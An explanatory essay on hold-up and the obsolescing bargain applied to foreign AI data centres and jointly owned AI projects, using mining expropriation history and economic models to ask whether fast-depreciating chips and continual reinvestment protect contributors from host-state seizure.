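# Fast-Depreciating AI Compute and Continuous Reinvestment as a Check on Hold-Up

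## Hold-up, sunk assets and shared AI projects

In economics, hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner after that partner has made an investment it cannot take back. Economists developed the idea in detail for contracts between firms, and international business scholars have long applied a very similar idea to companies that build mines, refineries and factories abroad. Hold-up is now relevant to artificial intelligence because companies have begun to build very expensive AI data centres in foreign countries, and several states might one day build and own such a centre together.

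A copper mine shows how hold-up works. Before a foreign company builds the mine, it can take its money to another country, so a government that wants the mine has to offer decent terms. Suppose the government promises to take only a small share of the operating profit, and the company spends $1 billion on a shaft, a crusher and a railway. That money is now a sunk investment, meaning the company cannot recover it by leaving or selling. Suppose also that the mine sells $300 million of copper a year and costs $100 million a year to run, leaving $200 million. If the government breaks its promise and takes $150 million of that, the company will protest but keep mining, because $50 million a year is better than nothing. It would never have built the mine for $50 million a year, but it has already spent the $1 billion. The government can also go further and seize the mine.

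### Quasi-rent and who can take it

The $200 million is a quasi-rent, which is what an asset earns above what it takes to keep it in use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) defines the term precisely using the example of a printing press. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and it would bring in $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000. A second publisher in the same location would pay $3,500. The first publisher can therefore push the price down almost to $3,500 and still keep the use of the press, taking nearly $2,000 a day from an owner who needed the full $5,500 to break even. If there were no second publisher nearby, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

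The owner's protection therefore depends on the next-best customer. A mine shaft has no such customer, because nobody can use it anywhere else. AI chips have buyers worldwide and can be moved by lorry, but an owner with chips in a foreign data centre can reach those buyers only by getting the chips out of the country or selling their computing time over a cable, and the host state controls both the border and the cable. The quasi-rent in a foreign data centre therefore comes more from the chips' location than from the chips themselves.

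Either party can hold up the other. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the press owner can threaten to pull the press out, and that the threat is credible even if it is illegal, because a delay of even a few days badly hurts a newspaper. Fear of hold-up also adds costs, because publishers keep standby presses they would not otherwise want and investors choose less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in. Firms can guard against hold-up through common ownership, where the newspaper buys the press, or through a long-term contract, enforced by a court or by the prospect of losing future business.

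When a company deals with a foreign state, the first remedy is mostly unavailable because nobody can buy the state, and the courts are weak. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, called international contracts practically impossible to enforce. A 1974 United Nations resolution affirmed each state's right to nationalise foreign property and to settle disputes over compensation in its own tribunals. International arbitrators can issue binding awards, but they cannot make the host state pay more than it is willing to.

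Retaliation has a mixed record too. After Sri Lanka nationalised the distribution facilities of American oil companies in 1962, the United States suspended aid, as American law then required. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities because, according to Thomas and Worrall, it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to lose. A penalty deters only while the other side can still avoid it, which matters for any plan to discipline an AI host by cutting off its supplies.

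### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called the mine's predicament the obsolescing bargain, in which a host's bargaining power grows once a foreign investor's money is sunk. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At the start the company has more bargaining power, because it can invest elsewhere or knows how to extract a mineral that the host cannot extract alone, so the host offers incentives. Once the company has built, the host can use its assets as leverage. If the project then turns out far more profitable than either side expected, the government sees large profits leaving the country and begins to think it made a bad deal. Meanwhile local people learn the trade, and local firms appear that could replace the foreign company. The host's demands rise,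 from higher taxes up to seizure.

In Vernon's account, the investor loses the option to walk away as soon as it spends the money, while the host's need for the investor fades more slowly, as skills spread and the asset keeps producing without fresh help. The mechanism is strongest where both happen. Natural resources were the obvious first place to look, because the ore stays in the ground, the equipment is useless anywhere else, and most of the spending comes before the first sale. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, noted that governments have taken foreign investments in mining and petroleum more often than those industries' share of total investment would predict, and listed sunk costs and volatile mineral prices among the explanations economists have proposed.

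Factories fit the model less well. According to Eden and colleagues, manufacturing investments tend to be smaller and easier to move, and the know-how behind them is harder to copy; when Stephen Kobrin and other scholars tested the model on manufacturers, the results were much weaker. Vernon kept to the idea for the rest of his career. In *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden (2000) recounted that in Vernon's last book, host governments ask the established investor, "What have you done for me lately?" A mining company often has no good answer, but a company that keeps bringing something new may have one.

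### How often governments have taken foreign assets

The best-known cases are in copper mining. Duncan (2006) recorded in *Price or politics?* that between 1967 and 1974, governments including those of Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia nationalised all or part of the foreign-owned copper mines in their countries. The share of world copper exports from mines in which a government held any equity rose from 2.5 per cent in 1960 to 43 per cent by 1970.

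Across all industries, governments in 76 less developed countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to divest between 1960 and 1976. This figure, which Thomas and Worrall took from Kobrin's *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (1980), includes formal expropriations, forced sales, extra-legal takings and forced renegotiations that transferred ownership. The firms' book value came to 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned stock in the countries concerned. In an older count, for 1956 to 1972, governments took nearly 20 per cent of assets without compensation, though Cuba accounted for most of that.

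The number of firms taken is a poor guide to the size of the losses. Kobrin preferred to count "acts", treating all the firms that a government took in one industry in one year as a single act, because counting firms would give 233 Sri Lankan tea estates 233 times the weight of one giant Chilean copper company. On that measure, Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, found 598 acts between 1960 and 1985, 374 of them by just 28 governments. The pace dropped sharply in the 1980s, partly because by 1976 governments had little foreign-owned mining and petroleum left to take.

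Kennedy traced mass seizures to political conditions: a colonial past, a nationalist leader backed by the army, and foreign control of the most important industries. Duncan, by contrast, examined records on seven minerals in 27 developing countries from 1960 to 2002 and found that seizures clustered in years of high prices, with no link to political crises except around independence. His explanation is that many contracts gave the host government a tax on exports, so when copper boomed, the company's profits rose much faster than the government's revenue. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kennedy studied regimes that took foreign firms in every major sector, while Duncan studied only minerals. Bargaining theory is much more useful for explaining how a government responds to a sharp rise in a foreign asset's value than for explaining a revolution. Such a response is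 also the more likely danger for an AI data centre if AI keeps growing in value.

Governments also use milder measures than outright seizure. Of the 50 cases in Duncan's records, 20 were seizures of assets, 12 were demands for a bigger ownership stake than the contract allowed, and 18 were tax rises aimed at the mining companies. Rich countries do this too. Duncan found the same pattern in Australia and Canada, and Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

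### What an AI project consists of

A mine is close to being one asset in one place. A frontier AI project, which trains or runs models near the limit of what anyone can build, has several parts that different parties can hold.

The site and its power supply, including any substation or gas plant, are fixed in the host country, and cheap energy is often the reason for building there. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points to abundant, low-cost energy in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while permits and overloaded grids slow construction in the United States.

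The chips are on the same site, but they may belong to the host's own company, a foreign AI developer or a third firm that rents them out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* records that Oracle owns the chips at one large American site and OpenAI uses them. A host that seizes a data centre gets the chips already in it, but not the new ones that would have been installed the next year.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Unlike a mine's assets, they can be copied, and whoever copies them can run the model. The developer can keep the only readable copy at home, so that seizing the foreign site yields no model. If the developer runs the model at that site, a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and the developer cannot get that copy back by recovering the building.

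Research knowledge (how to train the next model, which methods failed) is partly recorded in documents and code, but largely held by the people who did the work. Unlike the project's other assets, they can choose where to go. A government may keep engineers from leaving for a while, but it will find it hard to make them inventive. In mining, the equivalent skills spread to local workers over a decade or two, and Vernon's argument relies on this. How fast they would spread from an AI project depends on how much of the research happens in the host country and whom the project hires.

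In the Gulf, no single party holds everything an AI project needs. According to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy*, the Gulf states hold an important part of the infrastructure, while the United States holds the advanced chips, the large models, the cloud services and the companies able to operate them. The Middle East Institute treats energy, capital, connectivity, technical expertise and the newest chips as all necessary, so a country missing any one of them cannot seriously compete. If that is right, a host government that seizes some of the parts gains much less than one that seizes a working mine, unless it can find the rest elsewhere.

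### A foreign data centre and a joint project

Two arrangements raise the hold-up problem in different forms. In the first, which is already common, a foreign company owns or runs a data centre on a host's soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of their value, and 56 per cent of the value among those with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects. The host has a legal claim over such a centre because it stands on the host's soil, and the company's home government has one because it can give orders to its own companies. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends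 on who can enforce a claim and whether the company cooperates, not on the legal claim alone.

The largest example is a campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It is planned to draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcement, cited reports that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. It was unclear whether the American companies would own their chips or rent them from G42. The article named the shift of leverage over time as a key question. Washington could withdraw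 export licences. The Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips, perhaps because AI had become too important to leave under foreign control. Duncan found a motive similar to this last one in copper.

The UAE is now revising the plan for a different reason, the Iran war, which prompted a rethink of how and where to build critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A data center's location can be changed only before it is built, so an investor in the Gulf has to weigh the risk of missile attacks as well as taxes.

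In the second arrangement, several states or organisations own a project together. Each member contributes money, chips, models or people, and one member usually hosts the machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that computing power in foreign-located or foreign-owned data centres may be vulnerable to sabotage, price hikes and political interference, and every member except the host would face these risks. The host could seize the machines without soldiers or a nationalisation decree, by cancelling the other members' log-ins and continuing to run the machines itself. But the host is also an investor, and a seizure would break its relations with several partners at once and lose it a share in whatever they would have contributed next.

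In both arrangements the contributor's money is sunk once the centre is running, just as the mining company's is, but much of what the host could seize loses its value sooner. A government that took a copper mine in 1971 could expect to dig copper from it for decades, with equipment its own workers were learning to maintain. A government that takes a data centre gets a building and a power connection that last, but also chips that lose value within years and perhaps a model that rivals overtake within months. Eden and colleagues noted that a bargain need not obsolesce if the company can keep supplying new investments that the host wants. An AI project appears to need such investments just to keep its position. Does the short life of chips and models therefore mean that the host, unlike the mine's, needs its partners more after they have invested?

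## The case that continuing investment protects contributors

A host that seizes a project gains what is already on its soil but loses whatever the investor would have brought later. If the later deliveries are worth more to the host than the seizure, it has a reason to honour the agreement even though no court can compel it to. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, because each party keeps it as long as doing so is worth more than breaking it. On this view, the constant need for new chips and models makes contributors to an AI project safer than a mining company.

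Companies used this kind of protection before economists modelled it. Thomas and Worrall cite Theodore Moran's evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies invested in a series of steps instead of following the cheapest engineering plan, so that they would have something new to offer whenever the authorities pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. The project later resumed in six stages, and one executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there." Other companies kept introducing innovations, or chose technology that the host country would struggle to operate alone.

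Building several small refineries instead of one costs money, because one large plant is usually cheaper than six small ones. An AI company has to buy chips in stages anyway, so it may get at no extra cost a protection that Moran's chemical companies had to pay for.

### How the threat of no further investment works

Thomas and Worrall's model has one investor and one host, who deal with each other every year with no known end date. At the start of each year the investor decides how much to invest, knowing how the host has behaved so far. The year then turns out good or bad at random (the price of the product may be high or low, for example), and this and the investment together determine the output. Finally the host decides how much of the output to take. It can take the agreed payment or confiscate everything.

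If the host confiscates, the investor never invests again. In the basic version of the model, the host cannot run the project alone, so it earns nothing from then on. If the investor puts in less than it agreed to, the host confiscates that year's output and the relationship also ends.

With only one year to play, the host would always confiscate, and an investor who expected this would stay away. The same is true over many years if both sides know which year is the last. The host therefore holds back only because of what it expects to receive later, and it will honour the agreement when

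payment this year + β × (value of future payments) ≥ gain from seizure.

Here β is the discount factor, or what a unit received next year is worth today. A host with β = 0.9 values 100 next year as much as 90 now. In the basic version, the gain from seizure is this year's output.

In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, the best investment is 0.25 a year, which produces 0.5 and so leaves a surplus of 0.25. If the host receives the whole surplus every year, the payments are worth 0.25/(1 − β) to it, where β is its discount factor, while confiscation brings 0.5 once. The host does at least as well by honouring the agreement if β is 0.5 or more. If β is 0.9, a payment of 0.05 a year is enough, because it is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 to the host, and the investor can keep four-fifths of the surplus.

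The condition has to hold in every kind of year, and it is hardest to meet in the best years, when there is most to confiscate. This fits Duncan's finding that governments seized mines mainly when mineral prices were high. Thomas and Worrall propose an agreement that gives the host more after a good year, either immediately or by promising it more in the future.

### Depreciation and the minimum host share

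The basic version assumes that everything the investor brings wears out within the year, so the host can seize only output. Thomas and Worrall later let the equipment lose only a fraction δ of its value each year, so a host that seizes the project also gets the remaining equipment. If the host cannot use that equipment without the investor's expertise, it can sell it. The gain from seizure is then this year's output plus the value of the undepreciated capital, (1 − δ)K, where K is the capital in place, so a higher δ leaves less to seize.

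The host of an AI data centre might be able to run the chips, which could earn it more than selling them. Thomas and Worrall did not work out this case, but their condition allows for it, and a simple example extends the condition to it. Suppose a chip fleet yields 100 a year for as long as the contributor keeps replacing old chips, the host's β is 0.9, and δ is the fraction by which yearly output falls each year if nobody replaces any chips.

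If the host seizes the fleet and runs it unaided, it gets 100 this year, 100(1 − δ) next year, 100(1 − δ)² the year after, and so on. Today's value of that stream is

100/(1 − β(1 − δ)).

If the host honours the agreement and takes a share s of the output each year, it gets 100s every year without end, which is worth

100s/(1 − β).

Setting the two equal gives the smallest share that makes honouring the agreement worth as much to the host as seizure. This is the minimum host share:

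s* = (1 − β)/(1 − β(1 − δ)).

Seizing a mine that would lose 5 per cent of its output each year without new investment is worth 690, or almost seven years' full output, and s* is 69 per cent. For chips with δ = 30 per cent, seizure is worth 270 and s* is 27 per cent. Both rates are illustrative, and how quickly AI chips really lose value is a separate question. The host would have to receive the entire output if the asset never wore out, and 10 per cent if it became worthless within the year.

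The 27 per cent figure applies to a host that can keep the chips running as well as the contributor could. If the host cannot run them but can sell them, and the whole fleet cost 150 when new, the host gains the year's output, worth 100, and 0.7 × 150 = 105 from the sale. The minimum share then falls to about 21 per cent. A host that can neither run nor sell the chips gains only the year's output and needs a share of just 10 per cent. A contributor therefore has reason to care who has the skills to run the centre and who would buy seized chips, as well as how fast the chips age.

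A boom has the opposite effect. If output doubles for one year and then returns to normal, seizure is worth 370 and the agreement is worth 1,100s, so the host needs a 34 per cent share. An agreement that fixed its share at 30 per cent would survive ordinary years but fail in the boom year. A permanent doubling would leave s* unchanged, because it doubles the value of both choices. The host's choice therefore depends on whether it believes both that today's high value will last and that it will still get its share later.

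### What the contributor must earn

A low minimum share is of no use if the contributor cannot make a living from the rest. Each year the contributor has to replace the chips' lost value and earn a normal return on its money. If P is the price of the fleet, and the contributor pays for chips a year before they produce anything, the rest of the output must cover

(r + δ)P,

where r is the return the contributor could earn elsewhere. For someone with β = 0.9, r is 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.111. Thomas and Worrall use the same kind of cost in their version with lasting equipment.

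With P = 150 and δ = 30 per cent, the contributor needs about 62 of the 100 produced each year. That leaves at most 38 for the host, which requires at least 27, so any host share between 27 and 38 per cent keeps both sides in the project. With P = 200, the contributor needs 82, and the remaining 18 is too little for the host. Since no share satisfies both sides, a contributor who understood this would not build.

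The next table keeps the price at 150 and the yearly output at 100, and varies only the rate of depreciation.

| Depreciation rate (δ) | Value of seizure | Minimum host share | Contributor's yearly cost | Largest share the contributor can afford to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 690 | 69% | 24 | 76% |
| 30% | 270 | 27% | 62 | 38% |
| 50% | 182 | 18% | 92 | 8% |

Fast depreciation makes chips less tempting for the host to seize but more expensive to keep supplying, and at a depreciation rate (δ) of 50 per cent the added expense outweighs the reduced temptation. With these numbers, the highest purchase price an agreement can sustain is 225, when δ is about 11 per cent. The limit falls to 178 at 30 per cent and 134 at 50 per cent.

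The advantage of chips is clearer when the contributor's cost is the same fraction of output in both projects. The agreement holds for the chip fleet as long as that cost is at most 73 per cent of output, compared with 31 per cent for the mine. Many chip projects with fairly thin margins could therefore rely on a self-enforcing agreement, whereas a mine would have to be extremely profitable.

The example also assumes that both sides are equally patient, as Thomas and Worrall do. Schnitzer (1996), in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, assumed instead that the host values the future no more than the investor does, because a heavily indebted government cannot borrow and wants money soon. If the host's β is 0.8 and the contributor's remains 0.9, the minimum host share for the chips rises to 45 per cent, more than the 38 per cent that the contributor can afford at a price of 150. The Gulf states,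 with their large sovereign wealth funds, look more patient than Schnitzer's indebted host. But Just Security noted that falling oil prices or regional instability could leave them short of money. They may then start to prefer immediate cash.

### Why the terms still move towards the host

An agreement that prevents seizure can still become worse for the investor. Thomas and Worrall concluded in their published 1994 version that the investor's expected future returns decline over time, and they presented this as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Their result holds even when all the equipment wears out every year, so an investor cannot avoid the decline by bringing only short-lived assets.

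The decline comes from the timing of the investor's payments to the host. At the beginning, the host has little to lose by confiscating, so a large investment would tempt it to do so. The investor therefore starts small, pays the host nothing at first, and promises it large payments later. A host that cares only about the total value of its income does not mind the delay. As the promised payments get closer, they are worth more, so the host has more to lose by confiscating and the investor can safely invest more. But the investor eventually has to make those payments out of its own returns.

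Thomas and Worrall illustrate this with an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. A bad year produces nothing, and a good year produces four times the square root of the investment, so the best level of investment is 1. For β = 0.875, their formulas give the path below.

| Stage | Investment | Value of the host's expected income | Value of the investor's expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
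| Start | 0.26 | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| After one good year | 0.43 | 2.32 | 5.43 |
| After two good years | 0.70 | 2.98 | 4.97 |
| After three good years | 1.00 | 3.56 | 4.44 |

The host receives nothing in the first two good years. In the third it gets about 0.25 of the 3.36 produced, and from then on about 0.89 of the 4 produced in every good year. Bad years do not change the terms, and the terms never move back towards the investor, which Thomas and Worrall compare to a ratchet. With a less patient host (β = 0.625), investment never rises above 83 per cent of the best level, and the host ends up with all the expected profit.

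Here the investor knows from the start that its returns will fall, and it takes most of them early, whereas Vernon's mining companies expected one set of terms and got another. Real contracts have followed a similar pattern. Thomas and Worrall mention tax holidays, which free a new investor from tax for the first years, and the "fade-in" agreements of the early 1970s, which gradually transferred ownership to the host country. The Andean Pact countries in South America, for instance, required new foreign companies to sell a 51 per cent stake over 15 to 20 years.

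The drift also depends on who has more bargaining power at the start. The table shows the path that an investor with all the bargaining power would choose. If the investor promised the host 3.56 from the beginning, it could invest the full amount at once and the terms would not have to change. Together the two sides would get 8.00 instead of 7.38, but the investor would get 4.44 instead of 5.57. A contributor can therefore secure stable terms by making a more generous first offer, though it gives up its best years to do so.

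It is less certain how far this applies outside the model. Despite Kobrin's weaker results for manufacturers, Thomas and Worrall thought that their mechanism operates in manufacturing too, and that any opposing forces would have to be especially strong to overcome it. They cited one possible opposing force from Bennett and Sharpe's study of the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign carmakers and lobbied for them. The same could happen in a country whose banks, hospitals and software companies had built their services on a foreign developer's AI models.

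### Investment by instalments

Thomas and Worrall's investor spends money every year because its equipment keeps wearing out. Many other projects, such as a railway or a power station, need a certain total investment and are then finished. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) asked whether the threat to stop investing still protects the investor in such projects.

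Pitchford and Snyder studied an extreme form of hold-up, in which a seller invests, a buyer gets all the benefit, and no court can make the buyer pay. If the seller made the whole investment at once, the buyer would pay nothing, so the seller would not invest. Their model divides the investment into instalments. The seller makes a small part of it, the buyer repays the cost, the seller makes the next part, and so on. If the buyer ever fails to pay, the seller stops investing for good. After each round there is also a fixed chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason.

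The buyer pays for each instalment as long as it costs less than the buyer would lose if the rest never came. Each instalment brings the project nearer to completion and leaves the buyer less to lose, so the instalments have to shrink. The plan also requires that neither side know which instalment will be last. If they knew, the buyer would refuse to pay for it, so the seller would not make it. The one before would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier instalment.

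In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the chance of a breakdown after each round is 0.1 and the ideal total investment is 1. The first five instalments are about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. If the relationship ends after the first instalment, the two sides have still achieved 70 per cent of the best possible outcome, and after five they have achieved 91 per cent. Across all possible breakdowns, they achieve 90 per cent on average. The early instalments account for most of the benefit because the first units of investment are the most productive. However, in the best outcome they found, the buyer repays the seller's costs exactly and keeps all the gain.

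American public bodies already buy building work in a roughly similar way. Governments have used "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contracts for passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing in Baltimore, and these let either side stop after a stage that went badly. In Neher's model of venture capital, which Pitchford and Snyder discuss, an investor also pays in stages, but each stage adds to the collateral the investor can claim if the entrepreneur breaks the deal, so later instalments can grow. A contributor of chips to a foreign data centre is closer to Pitchford and Snyder's seller, because its earlier deliveries make poor collateral when they are on the host's soil, where the host can keep them.

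In an AI project, however, the instalments may not need to shrink. This is an inference from the two models, since neither pair of economists wrote about assets of this kind. Pitchford and Snyder's instalments get smaller because the work runs out. A chip fleet with δ = 30 per cent and a price of 150 needs 45 of new chips every year to stay the same size. The host therefore always has about the same amount to lose, and no delivery is naturally the last.

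Just Security calculated in 2025 that the planned campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is five times the reported yearly limit on the UAE's imports, so filling the site would take at least five years. If chips lost 30 per cent of their useful output each year, the full campus would need the equivalent of 750,000 new chips a year to maintain its output. This is one and a half times the reported limit, so the host would always need more chips.

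Steady replacement also helps with a weakness that Pitchford and Snyder admit. Their scheme assumes that observing and repaying each small instalment costs nothing. If every round carried a fixed cost, such as an inspection or a new round of licences, the later instalments would be too small to be worth it, both sides would foresee the end, and cooperation would unravel. Orders for replacement chips stay large enough to cover such costs. (Even in finite games the collapse may not be complete: in laboratory experiments, people often cooperate for several rounds when theory predicts that they should stop at once.)

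Continuing investment also gives less protection when it comes in large blocks, which is how AI companies tend to buy a new generation of chips. A contributor that replaces the whole fleet every few years has much more at risk on the day of delivery than one that replaces part of it each year. Buildings and power plants are even harder to buy in stages, and they do not need replacing for decades. A contributor that pays for them has sunk its money much as a mining company does, so it would be safer for the contributor to supply the chips and let the host pay for the site.

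### Patience and interrupted supply

In the usual account of hold-up, the parties invest first and bargain afterwards, and each invests too little because it expects the other to take part of the return. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, instead let the parties keep investing until they agree on how to divide the proceeds. They found that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are sufficiently patient. Any remaining waste arises because one party would do better by staying out altogether, not because of the division of the gains itself. The chip fleet priced at 200 fails for a similar reason, because the contributor cannot cover its costs after the host has taken the least it will accept.

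The parties' patience depends partly on whether they expect to be dealing with each other next year. Just Security noted that the Gulf agreements were made so quickly that they might not survive a change of party control in Congress and the White House. A host has less reason to behave well if deliveries might stop anyway.

In the chip example, if there is a 10 per cent chance each year that supply ends for reasons unrelated to the host's conduct, no share the contributor can offer is enough to deter seizure. If the contributor takes its chips home when supply ends, the agreement is worth 100s/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 526s, to the host, while seizure is still worth 270. The minimum host share rises from 27 to 51 per cent, but at a price of 150 the contributor can offer only 38 per cent. If the chips stay behind, the host needs about 34 per cent, but the contributor risks losing the fleet and can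 offer only about 28 per cent.

A supplier gains from being able to stop deliveries only if the host believes the supplier will stop them in response to a seizure and not otherwise. A government that cuts off chips for domestic political reasons, or to win an unrelated trade dispute, weakens the protection of its own companies' property abroad.

### Whether the investor would carry out the threat

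Every calculation so far assumes that a seizure ends the supply permanently. But ending the supply also hurts the investor, and the host knows this.

Schnitzer examined this cost in a model where a company makes one investment that never wears out and chooses each year whether to produce in the host country or move production abroad. The threat to move is credible only if production abroad is not too inefficient. But moving must not be too attractive either, because the host's reward for restraint comes out of the extra value of producing in its country. If that extra value is small, the host will take what it can today, because the company's payments over the years would be worth less.

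An investor's other options matter more for chips than for mines, because the next batch of chips can go to any country with a suitable data centre. Thomas and Worrall set the investor's return from those options at zero. In the chip example, the contributor has about 11 left after covering its costs of 62 and paying the host its minimum of 27. If it could earn a yearly profit of more than 11 by installing the same chips elsewhere, it would not accept the terms that restrain the host. The agreement therefore holds only if the host has a real advantage, such as cheaper power or faster permits.

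A host may also doubt that the supplier will *stay* away. After a seizure, the output is gone, and both sides would do better to start again than to have no relationship, so they could sign a new agreement the next day. A host that expects this has little to fear from seizing the output, and Thomas and Worrall acknowledge that this objection defeats their main solution.

Governments have often been reluctant to carry out such threats. Congress passed the law under which Sri Lanka lost its aid in response to Brazil, which had nationalised a telephone company in 1962 and not promptly agreed compensation. The United States never invoked the law against any other country and had in effect dropped it by 1973. Experience in Peru and Bolivia had led to the view that suspending aid was as likely to endanger American property as to protect it. Thomas and Worrall add that the United States generally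 held back from sanctions for fear of damaging its foreign relations. Withholding aid is a cruder threat than withholding chips, since it does nothing to the seized asset, but the diplomatic reasons for backing down would be much the same.

The chip example shows how long a supplier would have to stay away to deter seizure. Suppose the host seizes the fleet, runs it unaided for some years, and then resumes the partnership on the old terms. For the agreement to be worth keeping, the host needs a share of 59 per cent if the break lasts five years, 41 per cent if it lasts ten, and 27 per cent if it is permanent. At a price of 150, the contributor can give at most 38 per cent, which is enough only if the host expects a break of about twelve years. A chip supplier that is free to choose is unlikely to stay out of a rich market for that long. If the American government kept the supplier out, the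 policy would have to outlast any one president.

Thomas and Worrall also looked for a threat that the investor would have no reason to abandon. After a seizure, the investor can agree to return only on the terms that are best for itself, which are the ones it would have chosen at the start of the relationship. It would not insist on terms harsher for the host, because those would leave the investor worse off too. This milder threat can still prevent seizure, but only if the parties are more patient. In the example with an investment of 0.25 and an output of 0.5, the best level of investment now requires a β of about 0.71, up from 0.5.

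The host also gets much more if it knows that the investor will return after a seizure. If the investor would never return, a very patient host could end up with almost none of the yearly surplus of 0.25, because it would have so much to lose. If the investor will return, that host can count on at least one-sixth a year, or two-thirds of the surplus. With β = 0.9, this minimum is 64 per cent, so an investor that cannot commit to staying away can keep little more than a third of the surplus, even though the host never seizes anything.

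## The case that hosts gain leverage anyway

A host can raise a tax, charge more for electricity or attach a new condition to a licence without seizing a data centre, and the owner will usually go on operating because it cannot easily leave. On this view, Vernon's bargain applies to AI much as it did to copper, because a data centre is expensive, fixed in place and dependent on its host for power.

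The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* explicitly applies the obsolescing bargain to AI infrastructure, citing Vernon and Kobrin. Once a company has paid for a data centre or chip factory, the government can raise the tax rates it agreed before the investment, reopen the terms for land or power, require data to stay in the country or, in extreme cases, expropriate. According to the World Bank, companies fear sudden changes in the rules rather than regulation as such, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated places. They respond to this risk by demanding higher returns, committing for shorter periods or staying away.

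The World Bank makes this argument in a single paragraph and gives no example of a host treating an AI data centre this way. It also doesn't separate the chips, which soon need replacing, from the longer-lasting building.

*The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, described the same advantage from the host's side. A government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves the country from another continent. The paper compared hosts' possible influence to that of OPEC's oil exporters, since taking a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power offline could do real harm. CSIS was more cautious about the oil comparison, because computing depends on several chokepoints and no country can capture it at a single point.

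### The parts that last

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the cost of a 200-megawatt AI training campus at about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility, and $0.4 billion for substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives almost the same split, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt of server power. Bank of America research used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts the share for computing equipment higher, at about 80 per cent. On these estimates, the site and its power supply account for between a fifth and a third of the initial cost.

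No single item dominates that remainder. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that generators and turbines make up about 6 per cent of total spending, transformers 5 per cent, and backup power supplies and cooling 4 per cent each, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

The site's share shrinks further over time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a data centre that runs for twelve years and replaces its chips every four. The company buys chips three times and the site once, so if each fleet costs the same, the site makes up only 8 to 14 per cent of its spending on the two. The yearly bill also depends largely on how long the equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

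Investors expect the site to earn money for much longer than any one fleet of chips. The planned leases at Hyperion, a very large US campus that Meta will rent, run from 2029 to 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh warned that buildings can also go out of date. A rack of ordinary servers once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 and needs liquid cooling, so an owner may have to rebuild the cooling and wiring well before 2049. The land and the grid connection should keep their value better, since every generation of chips needs them.

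According to Covington's *Tips for US investors eyeing Middle East data centers* (2025), most data centres in the Gulf stand on land that investors have long-term rights to use but do not own, and some areas bar people from outside the Gulf from owning land.

A grid connection costs far less than the chips but can take years to get. Leaving out the effects of the Iran war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre typically takes about 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These averages include projects that start operating on power from their own gas turbines. Waiting for a grid connection can take longer, such as five years or more in much of the United Kingdom. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive on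 average, and sometimes five.

The UAE builds data centres quickly partly because officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects. In a dispute, the same officials could direct those utilities to serve a foreign data centre last. A developer in the United States has to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments, which slows construction but also makes it harder for any one official to threaten its power supply.

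### Pressure short of seizure

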